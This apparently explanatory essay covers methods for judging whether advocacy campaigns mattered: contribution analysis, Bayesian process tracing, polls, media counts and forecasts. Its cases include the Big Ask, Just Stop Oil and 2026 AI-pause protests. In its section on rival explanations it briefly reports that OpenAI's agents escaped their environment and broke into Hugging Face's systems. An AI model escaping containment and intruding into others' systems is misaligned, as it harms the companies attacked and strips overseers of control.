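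For a funder, the most serious limitation is that finding that a campaign contributed doesn't show how much it contributed. For example, the Big Ask could have raised the chance of a climate law by 2008 from 5 per cent to 80 per cent, or from 70 per cent to 80 per cent. An evaluator could find the same postcards, private remarks and six-week gap in both cases and write the same story, even though the campaign's effect would be 75 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second.

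Mayne usually told evaluators to rephrase the question of how much a campaign contributed, though he later worked with Giel Ton on scores for ranking the importance of different causes. He had a good reason to avoid percentage shares. If the bill needed both the Friends of the Earth proposal and Cameron's endorsement, each could be credited with the whole result, and there is no correct way to divide the credit. But a funder needs to know how much the campaign changed the probability of the result, not its share of the credit, and that change is well defined even when one cause can't work without another. Hopkins says contribution analysis is unsuitable for questions about return on investment. Process tracing, which gives each piece of evidence a formal weight, can make an evaluator more confident that a campaign helped, but it doesn't measure how much the campaign helped either.

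### Using it before a campaign has won

Evaluators usually start a contribution analysis from a success and work backwards, so their studies can show how campaigns win but not how often they do. An AI campaigner who cites the Big Ask should also count the petitions that ministers ignored even though hundreds of MPs had signed them.

Contribution analysis can be useful even to a campaign that hasn't changed a law, because it can examine an intermediate outcome or, as Hopkins notes, the absence of change. PauseAI UK could use it to assess whether its open letter helped the AI Security Institute get early access to Gemini 3 Pro. One rival explanation to test is that Google DeepMind had already planned to give access. Emails or meeting notes from before the letter could settle this if they were released.

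Campaigners can also use contribution analysis before a campaign ends, to find out which part of their package is missing. At the end of November 2005, an evaluator of the Big Ask would have found that postcards were persuading MPs to sign, that more than 200 had done so, and that the environment secretary still opposed a new law. The evaluator could sensibly have advised the campaign to spend less effort on the next hundred signatures and more on finding a party leader with a reason to want the bill. Cameron became Conservative leader the following month.

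## How does process tracing weigh the evidence for a claimed effect?

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single event by looking for the traces each possible cause would have left. It overlaps with contribution analysis, and evaluators often combine the two, but process tracing adds a rule for weighing each piece of evidence.

David Miliband's request for a paper on the Big Ask's proposal is undated. The probability that he made it before David Cameron endorsed the bill is perhaps 70 per cent if the campaign was influencing him directly, but perhaps 20 per cent if he was only reacting to Cameron. Evidence that he asked before the endorsement, such as an August date on the request, would therefore be 3.5 times as probable if the campaign had influenced him directly as if it had not. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and process tracing consists largely of finding evidence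 for which it is far from one.

### The four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four tests of evidence for a claim, such as the claim that a protest helped to change a company's policy. The tests differ in how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false.

A friendlier tone in the company's press releases after the protest is a **straw in the wind**. It is slightly more likely if the claim is true, but companies change their tone for many reasons.

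Evidence that the executives had heard of the protest is a **hoop test**. If the protest influenced them, they had almost certainly heard of it, so finding that they hadn't would greatly weaken the claim. But they could easily have heard of it and ignored it, so this evidence supports the claim only slightly.

An internal email giving the protest as a reason for the change would be a **smoking gun**. Finding one would strongly support the claim, because hardly anyone would write it if it were false. Its absence is only weak evidence against the claim, since few executives would put that reason in writing even if it were true.

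A **doubly decisive** test requires evidence that is almost certain to exist if the claim is true and almost certain not to exist otherwise. A complete and honest record of the executives' reasons would qualify, but nobody keeps such a record.

The table gives invented probabilities for each kind of evidence. The last two columns give the number by which an evaluator should multiply the odds of the claim after looking for that evidence.

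| Test | Probability of the evidence if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Multiply the odds by, if found | Multiply the odds by, if not found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop test | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Smoking gun | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.005 | 190 | 0.05 |

In *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, Befani (2021) describes smoking-gun evidence as what someone hoping to confirm a theory would "love to see", and hoop-test evidence as what that person would "hate not to see". People at her workshops kept confusing the two, which helped convince her that evaluators should write down the probabilities.

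### Bayes' rule

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 20 per cent has odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after someone has seen a piece of evidence:

New odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. If the old probability was 20 per cent, the old odds were 0.25. If the evidence is 3.5 times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, the new odds are 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875, and the new probability is 0.875 ÷ 1.875, or 47 per cent.

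When the evaluator looks for a piece of evidence and doesn't find it, the ratio uses the two probabilities of not finding it. For the hoop test in the table, these are 0.05 and 0.40, so failing the test divides the odds by eight.

The old probability, or prior, is the evaluator's estimate before seeing the evidence. A good place to start is a base rate, such as how often similar protests have changed similar policies, though nobody has counted these for most kinds of campaign.

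### Ghana's health insurance figures

Gavin Stedman-Bryce's 2013 evaluation of Ghana's Universal Health Care campaign was an early application of these ideas to advocacy. Befani and Stedman-Bryce later reworked the study as *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (2017). Befani believes the 2013 evaluation was the first use of process tracing in development evaluation.

In 2011 the campaigners published a report arguing that Ghana's national health insurance scheme might cover as little as 18 per cent of the population, when official figures put coverage above 60 per cent. The National Health Insurance Authority attacked the report but later changed how it counted members, and the new method gave 34 per cent for 2010. A contribution claim would be that the report helped bring about this change.

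The claim passes one hoop test easily, because the authority attacked the report and so must have read it. This adds little support, since the authority would probably have defended its figures whether or not it later changed them. Minutes of the meeting that approved the new method would be much more useful. A citation of the report in those minutes would be close to a smoking gun. A plan for the recount drawn up before the report came out would count strongly against the claim.

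Befani and Stedman-Bryce hope their method, Contribution Tracing, will reduce confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only evidence that fits what one already believes. The method gives evaluators explicit criteria for choosing what data to collect and for measuring their confidence in a finding. These criteria help most if the evaluator sets them before looking for evidence. An evaluator who finds an email that supports the claim and only then estimates how probable it was will be tempted to choose a number that favors the claim.

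The result is a level of confidence that the campaign contributed to the fall from over 60 per cent to 34 per cent, not an estimate of how much of the fall it caused. The recount itself did not give anyone health insurance.

### Numbers or words

Evaluators disagree about whether to use Bayes' rule explicitly. *Process Tracing as a Practical Evaluation Method* (2020) compares six evaluations of attempts to influence people, often decision-makers. The cases include Oxfam America's advocacy on climate and energy, a Canadian government commitment to girls' education in crises, and support for the Least Developed Countries Group, which negotiates for poor countries at climate talks. The paper draws lessons about who takes part in the evaluation, how it uses the theory of change, which version of process tracing it adopts and how it limits bias.

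In *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice*, Aston and Wadeson (2023) draw on three versions of the method and recommend a "middle path" that keeps the four tests but replaces the formal calculation with rubrics, which are written descriptions of what counts as weak or strong evidence. They also see value in having the people involved in a programme help judge it.

Rubrics have the advantage that participants can understand and challenge them. Nobody knows whether the probability of an executive mentioning a protest in an email is 0.10 or 0.05, so a result of 26.4 per cent looks more exact than the guesses behind it. Befani accepts that the formal method takes time to learn and that few evaluators know it. Her compromise is to let people state their confidence in words, such as "highly confident", and have a specialist convert these into probability ranges.

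But evaluators can use the same words and still disagree widely. Two may both call an email "strong evidence" when one has a likelihood ratio of 5 in mind and the other 50. If both start with a 20 per cent probability that the claim is true, the first should end at 56 per cent and the second at 93 per cent. A funder choosing between grants would want to know this, so it's worth writing the numbers down, even as rough estimates.

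### What the protesters wanted and what the leaders said

In September 2026 the leaders of four big AI companies publicly supported slower development, less than six months after protesters marched to three of those companies' offices. Did the protests contribute to this?

On its page for the San Francisco march of 21 March, Stop The AI Race (2026) asked Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to commit publicly to a "conditional global pause". Each lab would promise to stop if every other lab did, the same promise the campaign sought in July, and independent auditors would check compliance. Dada (2026), in *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*, reported a crowd of nearly 200 and no public response from any of the companies.

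*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records the order in which the leaders spoke on Saturday 12 September. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published an essay saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. An hour later, Musk wrote, "Dario is right." At 12.30 p.m., Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but that "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment".

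None of these statements met the March demand. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators on these terms whatever its rivals did. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

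The proposal resembles the demand in that both rely on outsiders to check compliance and on rivals acting together. But the protesters wanted each leader to promise to stop on stated conditions, and none made that promise. The organisers didn't act as if they had won, either, since within about a week Trazzi was planning another march to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause themselves.

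An evaluator should therefore test the modest claim that, without the protests, the leaders' statements of support for slowing would have come later, been weaker or not come at all. Much of this depends on Amodei's decision to publish his essay. The other three leaders were responding to it, so counting their replies as three further successes for the protesters would exaggerate the evidence.

### The rival explanations

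The most obvious rival explanation is that AI systems had begun to do alarming things. In August OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were meant to stay in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its development as a result. Amodei says he changed his mind because of this incident and because AI progress had accelerated sharply since roughly the summer, as AI increasingly helped to build the next generation of AI. He adds that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers.

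People don't always know or state their real reasons, so Amodei's account is not conclusive. But the timing fits it, because the break-in came only weeks before the essay, while the March protest came almost six months before. His proposal also fits, because the evaluators would report incidents and check how companies train their models.

Pressure from inside the companies is another rival explanation. On 28 July, 1,134 employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", the staff petition that later passed 1,200 signatures. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A few days before the essay, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused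 it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

The leaders' wording is better evidence for the letter's influence than for the protests'. Amodei and Altman both spoke of "pacing the frontier", while the protesters had demanded a "pause". We would expect similar wording if the essay grew out of the letter, but a chief executive might also avoid the word "pause" because protesters were chanting it.

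The protests could have influenced the letter, just as the Big Ask influenced Cameron. Former AI company employees joined the March protest, and the July protest took place 17 days before the letter appeared. An evaluator could ask the people who drafted the letter when they began and whether they discussed the protests. If a draft existed in May, the July protest can't have prompted the letter, though the March protest still might have.

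The companies also had reason to expect regulation. On 4 September, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged them to coordinate on the pace of frontier AI development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). When Berkowitz wrote, congressional elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to stay in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly backing safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

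David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, offered a more cynical version of this explanation. He dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their statements would look like "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape rules in their own favour. Leading companies might well profit from rules that hold back their competitors. But on the same day, Altman confirmed that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do, which is an odd choice for a company trying only to make money.

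At first sight, the protesters have a better case with Hassabis. In September 2025 they asked him to commit to stopping if every other lab did. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said he was open to it, and Stop The AI Race concluded that "public pressure works". The order of events is only weak, "straw in the wind" evidence that the protesters influenced him. The obvious check is whether Hassabis had said anything similar before September 2025. The organisers also report that Amodei said at Davos he would agree to a pause with Hassabis if coordination were possible. That was two months before the march on Amodei's office, so the march can't have given him the idea.

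### Putting numbers on the protesters' claim

The probabilities in this calculation are invented. Suppose an evaluator gives the protesters' claim a prior probability of 20 per cent and looks for two pieces of evidence.

The hoop test is whether the leaders, or the people advising them, knew about the demand. The evaluator sets the probability that they knew at 0.95 if the protests contributed and 0.60 if they didn't. The first figure is below 1 because the protests could have had an indirect influence through staff or politicians. The smoking gun is an internal record that cites the protests as a reason for supporting a slowdown. The evaluator gives this a probability of 0.10 if the protests contributed and 0.005 if they didn't.

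In 10,000 hypothetical situations like this one, the protests contributed in 2,000, and the leaders knew of the demand in 1,900 of those. The leaders also knew of the demand in 4,800 of the 8,000 situations where the protests made no difference. If the evaluator confirms that the leaders knew, the probability that the protests contributed is 1,900 out of 6,700, or 28 per cent.

The evaluator then searches for the internal record. It turns up in 190 of the 1,900 situations where the protests contributed and in 24 of the 4,800 where they didn't. If the evaluator finds it, the probability that the protests contributed is 190 out of 214, or about 89 per cent. If not, the probability is 1,710 out of 6,486, or about 26 per cent.

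Once the evaluator knows that the leaders had heard of the demand, the chance of finding the record is only about 3 per cent. A funder can expect the study to move the estimate from 20 to 26 per cent, which may not be worth the fee.

The answer also depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior | Leaders did not know of the demand | They knew, but no record turns up | They knew, and a record turns up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
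| 5% | 0.7% | 7% | 63% |
| 20% | 3% | 26% | 89% |
| 50% | 11% | 59% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 85% | 99% |

A sceptic who starts at 5 per cent and a supporter who starts at 50 per cent will still disagree widely if the search finds nothing. Finding a record would bring both above 60 per cent.

The likelihoods are also debatable. The protesters stood outside the companies' offices and got press coverage, so the leaders would probably have heard of the demand even if it had no effect on them. If that likelihood is set at 0.90 instead of 0.60, passing the hoop test and finding no record would leave the probability at 19 per cent, slightly below where it started.

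The evaluator needs to define the smoking gun carefully. A security team might well write about a protest outside the building, and a communications team might draft a polite reply, even if neither document had any bearing on policy. If the definition were loose enough to count such records, so that the probability of finding one was 0.10 if the protests made a difference and 0.02 if they did not, finding one would raise the probability of an effect to only 66 per cent.

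### Private records and repeated evidence

Companies have little reason to open their files to an evaluator. Befani recalls learning from one evaluation how sensitive requests for normally confidential information can be. If Anthropic refuses to share its records, the evaluator has not run the smoking gun test, so the probability should stay at 28 per cent. Recording the refusal as "no evidence found" would be a mistake.

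Evaluators can also interview former employees, who have more freedom to talk, or ask the people who wrote the July letter for dated drafts. They can write down now what they would look for, so that nobody can adjust the test to fit the documents if a leak or a court case releases them in a few years.

Another common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose an evaluator finds two internal emails that cite the protests, each with a likelihood ratio of 20. Multiplying the odds by both ratios gives a probability above 99 per cent. But if the second email only repeats the first, it adds almost nothing, and the probability should stay at about 89 per cent. The evaluator should ask how probable the second email was given the first, both if the claim is true and if it is false. The problem is especially common with news stories, because ten of them may rely on one press release, and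 with interviews of campaigners who have discussed their success with each other for months.

### Causes that are true together

When several explanations may be true at once, treating evidence for one as evidence against the others can lead to seriously wrong conclusions.

Suppose an evaluator considers only two explanations of the September statements and gives the protests a probability of 20 per cent and the Hugging Face break-in 80 per cent. Amodei then names the break-in as a reason in his essay. If the chance of him doing so was 90 per cent if the break-in mattered and 10 per cent if it didn't, the probability for the protests falls from 20 per cent to under 3 per cent.

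A better list has four possibilities: both causes mattered (18 per cent), only the protests did (2 per cent), only the break-in did (70 per cent), or neither did (10 per cent). The probability that the protests mattered still starts at 20 per cent. The same passage in the essay raises it only slightly, because the passage shows that the break-in mattered but not whether the protests did too.

Even with the better list, the protesters' claim still needs evidence that distinguishes "only the break-in" from "both", such as a leader having mentioned their demand in the meetings where the company decided what to say. A critic can't refute the claim just by pointing out that the break-in mattered more. Showing that the leaders had mixed motives doesn't support it either, since commercial interest and fear of regulation could explain those without any protest.

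### A high probability of a small effect

Befani and Mayne describe their combined approach as a shift from assessing impact to assessing confidence about impact. The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research organisation, also uses the method. Its *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* states that the method can explain how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect.

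A funder should care about the size of an effect as well as whether it occurred. If the protests had caused Amodei to publish his essay one day earlier, the claim about the September statements would be true, and an internal email could raise its probability to 89 per cent, even though the protests would have achieved almost nothing.

Suppose an evaluator is 89 per cent sure that one campaign contributed to a company's decision, but if it did, it raised the chance of that decision by only one percentage point. A second campaign has a 26 per cent chance of having contributed, but if it did, it raised the chance by 20 points. The expected effects are 0.89 and 5.2 percentage points, so the second campaign's expected effect is nearly six times as large, even though the evidence that it contributed is weaker. A funder who supported only campaigns with well-documented contributions would choose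 the first, despite its smaller expected effect.

Evaluators can partly close this gap by stating the size of the effect in the claim. "Without the protests, Anthropic would not have supported a slowdown until at least 2027" is harder to prove than "the protests contributed", but much more useful if true. It also needs different evidence. An email citing the protests would barely support it, while a plan from early August to say nothing about slowing down before the new year would help to show how late the statement might have been. The evaluator would still have to show that the protests, not the break-in, changed the plan.

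## What can surveys and counts of public discussion detect?

Public opinion, news coverage and debate in Parliament change far more often than the law does, so an evaluator can look for changes in them within weeks of a march. But it is hard to separate a campaign's effect from the effect of other news. For example, the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026 would probably have made people more worried about AI even if nobody had marched.

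### Polls and panels

In a repeated poll, researchers ask a new sample of people the same question every few weeks or months to measure how much opinion has changed across the public as a whole. To separate a campaign's effect from that of background news, the evaluator needs a comparison that the news reached but the campaign didn't, such as a town where the campaigners held no events. A second poll question can also serve as the comparison. If support for an AI pause rises after a march, but worry about AI-made fake videos rises just as much, the news is a more likely cause than the march.

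In a panel survey, the same people answer questions before and after an event. The evaluator compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people. If answers in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.7, a panel needs only about 30 per cent as many people as each of two fresh samples would for the same precision. But some people drop out, and those who answered questions about a protest group may then notice it more in the news.

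*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a very cheap survey that questioned the same people twice. About 180 people came to a talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and 89 of them filled in matching anonymous forms before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change. This is weak evidence of lasting persuasion, because the audience chose to come and answered in the room, minutes after hearing the argument. The authors were also the speaker and the moderator. Asking again a month later would have helped show whether the change lasted.

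### The Just Stop Oil surveys

Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas projects, began blockading refineries and fuel depots on 1 April 2022. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, commissioned three nationally representative YouGov surveys and published the results as *Disruptive climate protests in the UK*. YouGov surveyed 2,057 people before the protests (29 March), 2,030 during them (9 April) and 2,160 after most of them had taken place (19 April). Almost all the respondents were new each time.

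The researchers tested five measures and found no loss of support for climate policies. Average support for the group's goals rose from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale, a difference that chance could easily explain. Concern about climate change didn't change either. Yet 56 per cent of people opposed the protests themselves, and 18 per cent supported them.

This is fairly good evidence against a large, immediate backfire. The confidence interval for support for the goals ran from a fall of 0.03 standard deviations to a rise of 0.10. On a yes-or-no question that split the public evenly, a fall of 0.03 would be about one percentage point. But the surveys measured the combined effect of the protests and everything else that happened at the time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a major report on 4 April, and if that raised support, it could have hidden a small backlash.

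The protests may also have made people more willing to take part in activism, but the survey evidence for this is weaker. The rise was 0.07 standard deviations, which would be significant on its own (p = 0.02) but was not after the researchers adjusted for having tested five measures (p = 0.09). They estimated that the share of people willing to take part rose from 8.7 to 11.3 per cent, or by 1.7 million people. That total seems to include children, and for adults alone it would be about 1.4 million. In a press release from Just Stop Oil, the lab's director, James Ozden, said simply that the likelihood of people taking action "has increased".

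The third survey helped the researchers distinguish the effect of the protests from that of other events. The climate report and a new government energy strategy both came out by 6 April, so any effect they had should have appeared by 9 April. Willingness to talk to friends about the environment rose significantly only after 9 April, which suggests the protests were the cause. Willingness to contact an MP rose before then, and the researchers accept that they can't separate the causes of that rise.

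One critic argued that the surveys were very prone to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. A protest is a sign that many people admire climate action, so the bias could be stronger afterwards and could even hide a backlash. Ozden replied that the bias should be roughly constant across the three surveys, and that people who mostly disapproved of the protests would feel little pressure to please the protesters. He added that his team had given the polling little weight. The critic answered that people can dislike protesters and still want to sound green. The critic is right that comparing surveys from before and after a protest doesn't remove a bias that the protest creates, but nobody knows how large that bias was. It is a bigger problem for a question about one's own future good deeds than for a question about oil licences.

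Another reader wondered whether a few days was too soon for a backlash to appear. The lab conceded that it would have missed a later one, but expected to see some sign at the height of the disruption. The same reader suggested checking whether people who had heard more about Just Stop Oil had changed more. The lab had rejected this because people who already care about the climate are more likely to have heard of the group.

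A panel avoids part of that problem. The lab later questioned the same people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week trying to block the M25 motorway around London. *Radical tactics can increase support* reports increased support for more moderate climate groups and some signs of polarisation.

### Counting words

To measure news coverage, an evaluator picks phrases and outlets, then counts how many articles use each phrase per week. This measures what editors chose to publish. The evaluator can do a similar count in the official record of Parliament, but counting speakers is better than counting mentions, since one keen MP can produce dozens of mentions. Finding PauseAI UK's phrases in speeches it drafted for MPs would show that it has access to those MPs, not that its ideas had spread.

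Search data measure curiosity, including among people who hate the campaign. Google Trends gives only relative figures, but these can be used to compare campaigns. Social Change Lab found that searches for Just Stop Oil peaked at 3 per cent of the earlier peak for Extinction Rebellion, which may help to explain why its surveys found so little effect.

Counting terms specific to a campaign's ideas is a good way to separate its effect from that of the news. Jelani Ince, Zackary Dunivin and colleagues did this for Black Lives Matter, the American movement against police violence and racism. Police killings caused both the protests and much of the news coverage, so more talk of police violence would have been weak evidence of the movement's effect. The researchers instead tracked more than three dozen terms linked to the movement, such as "systemic racism" and "prison abolition", across Google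 searches, Twitter, national news and Wikipedia visits, according to the University of Washington's *How Black Lives Matter protests sparked interest, can lead to change* (2022). Asercion (2022) reports in the university's sociology news that people searched for the terms up to 100 times more during the protests. A year after most of the protests, interest was still up to ten times its earlier level.

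"Up to 100 times" describes the largest rise, and a small number of new searches can multiply the total for a term that hardly anyone searched for before. A killing may also lead people to look up systemic racism even if no one protests. The persistence is harder to explain without the protests, because news of a single event usually fades within weeks. However, these protests involved millions of people, and a search doesn't show that the searcher agreed with anything. Gethin and Pons compared many American protest movements and found that most raised attention without changing opinions.

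Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, combined media analysis with opinion surveys and found a similar gap. Just Stop Oil got plenty of coverage but did little to broaden awareness of climate change. It did make new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue, and politicians had to respond publicly. That is encouraging for a small group with one precise demand, and an evaluator who counted only mentions of "climate change" would have missed it.

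An article about AI may present it as a danger to human survival, a threat to jobs or a race with China, and counting phrases doesn't show which frame the article uses. To track frames, two people first label a few hundred articles by hand using written definitions. A language model then labels the same articles, and if its labels match theirs often enough, it labels the rest.

When a frame is rare, a model's false hits can outnumber its correct ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 articles discuss a pause, and the model finds 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It will produce 180 correct hits and 490 false ones. The evaluator should check the hits by hand and use the same version of the model throughout, because a software update could otherwise look like a change in the news.

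### Interviews with people who would know

The bellwether method uses interviews to detect changes in the thinking of the few people who influence what the government takes up. The evaluator chooses perhaps 15 well-placed people, such as party advisers, senior officials and political journalists, at least half of whom have no special link to the issue. The interviewer tells them only the broad topic, say technology policy, asks what they expect the government to act on in the next two years, and mentions the campaign's demand only later. If an adviser brings up an AI pause unprompted, that is much better evidence that it has reached the agenda than if the adviser only recognises the phrase.

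To connect a change to the campaign, the interviewer asks people where they first came across the idea, and repeats the interviews some months later. Suppose three of 15 people raise a pause unprompted in January and nine do so in July. If most of the nine trace it to Dario Amodei's essay, the marchers have a weak claim to having caused the increase. People forget where they heard things. They also tend to be polite, so the interviewer shouldn't come from the campaign. Some of the people in the second round should be new, because the first interview may have given people the idea.

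### What the AI trackers show

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, and most polls measure attitudes only once. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked one question every year since 2021, and McClain and Park (2026) give the results in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Fox News and Gallup also repeat their questions, as do Quinnipiac University (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and, in Britain, King's College London (*Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 2026).

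| Pollster and group | Answer | Earlier | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, US adults | More concerned than excited | 52% (2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Fox News, US registered voters | Concerned about AI | 56% (2023) | 66% |
| Gallup, US adults aged 18–29 | AI does more harm than good | 36% (2025) | 47% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University, US adults | More harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
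| King's College London, UK adults | More risks than benefits | 48% (October 2023) | 52% (June 2026) |

Pew's figure was 38 per cent in December 2022, so almost the entire rise came in the first months after ChatGPT's release. PauseAI, founded in 2023, has done nearly all its campaigning while the national figure stayed flat. Concern might have fallen without PauseAI, so the flat figure doesn't show that its campaigning failed. Concern also changed considerably within some age groups. Between 2024 and 2026, it rose from 39 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 56 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64.

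Fox may show a rise where Pew doesn't because Pew offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37 per cent chose in 2026. Someone who becomes more worried but remains excited can stay in Pew's middle group while joining Fox's concerned one. In Quinnipiac's two polls, the share expecting harm in daily life barely changed, even though the July march, the staff petition, the Hugging Face break-in and the AI leaders' calls to slow down all happened between them. A march of 300 people is therefore unlikely to change that share enough for a poll to detect.

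Two polls from June 2026 found very different age gaps in concern about AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 41 per cent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, against 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. In Pew's poll, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups was only four points. The institute polled 1,007 likely voters, so its youngest group was probably small, and young people who are likely to vote may differ from those who aren't.

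Question wording can change poll results more than a campaign can. In the institute's poll, 57 per cent supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent did when the alternative came with safeguards. A group that asked the first version in January and the second in June could report a 19-point fall even if nobody had changed their mind. Similarly, 71 per cent of Americans told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs nationally, but Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* found that only 23 per cent were worried about losing their own job to it in 2026.

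Unrelated polls are also easy to mistake for a trend. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) covered a poll by different researchers. The 14-point difference doesn't show a rise, because one poll surveyed voters and the other surveyed Americans generally.

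A similar mistake may lie behind a claim that the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, found falling concern about loss of control. The foundation's 2025 announcement, *On the Razor's Edge*, describes one survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, and one survey can't show a fall. If anything, the announcement presents concern about AI as close to becoming mainstream. A later paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. *Messages, frames and messengers*, an essay on AI communication, adds that such messages did worst in the paper's tests. But a message can do worse than others even if concern about its subject hasn't fallen.

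Survey results also depend on how respondents are recruited. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and left out opt-in polls, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3 per cent with a randomly recruited panel. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* argues, however, that no method always works, and that opt-in polls did better in the 2020 presidential election. When surveys are used to track change, a constant bias distorts the results less than a change of method halfway through.

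Surveys can show that people are concerned about AI without showing that they consider it a priority. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", but the question didn't ask them to give anything up. A politician will care more about how many voters name AI, unprompted, when asked what will decide their vote.

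### What a small group could afford

A small group can't afford polls large enough to detect one march's effect on national opinion. It can follow national opinion for free through existing tracking polls, and spend a few thousand pounds looking for its effect where it should be larger.

Before the march, the organisers write down a phrase tied to their demand, such as "conditional pause", a comparison phrase that the same news would affect, such as "AI regulation", and the outlets they will search. They then count articles containing each phrase in the eight weeks before the march and the eight weeks after, leaving out reports of the march itself. Suppose the first phrase goes from four articles a week to 12 and the second from 200 to 300. The news alone might have raised the first phrase by the same 50%, to six, which leaves six articles a week unexplained. The organisers then repeat the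 calculation around 20 randomly chosen dates with no march. If four of those dates also produce an excess of six or more, the result is weak evidence that the march increased coverage.

The group can run a small panel of people it reaches directly, surveying them before an event, just after it and a month later. One question should ask them to rank AI against issues such as housing and health care. Another should ask about something they have done, such as writing to their MP. If the group delivers leaflets, it can pair similar streets and toss a coin to decide which street in each pair gets them first, using the other for comparison. An outsider can interview a dozen advisers and journalists before the march and six months later.

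The group should send its funder all the results, not only the impressive ones, together with the plan it wrote beforehand.

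## Can forecasts stand in for outcomes that have not happened?

Years before Parliament votes on a law, forecasters can estimate the probability that it will pass, and they can revise that estimate the day after a march. Funders and organisers could use these forecasts in three ways. They could ask forecasters how likely a law is to pass with and without a campaign, and treat the difference as the campaign's effect. They could check whether forecasts change when the campaign acts. Or organisers could write down what they expect at each step of their theory of change, for the funder to score later.

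Many public forecasts come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* gives an example in which people bet on whether carbon dioxide emissions will rise over ten years. If the odds are four to one in favour, the market's probability of a rise is about 80 per cent.

### With the march and without it

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome if another event happens. A funder might ask how likely Britain is to pass a law pausing AI development if PauseAI UK marches next spring, and how likely it is if the group doesn't march. On a prediction market, traders in a conditional forecast get their money back if the condition isn't met.

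The difference between the two answers usually isn't the effect of the march, because campaigners choose when to march. Suppose half of all years are good for AI regulation, with a 5 per cent chance of a law, and half are bad, with a 1 per cent chance. Organisers march in 80 per cent of the good years, when ministers seem persuadable, and in 20 per cent of the bad ones. Suppose also that marching has no effect.

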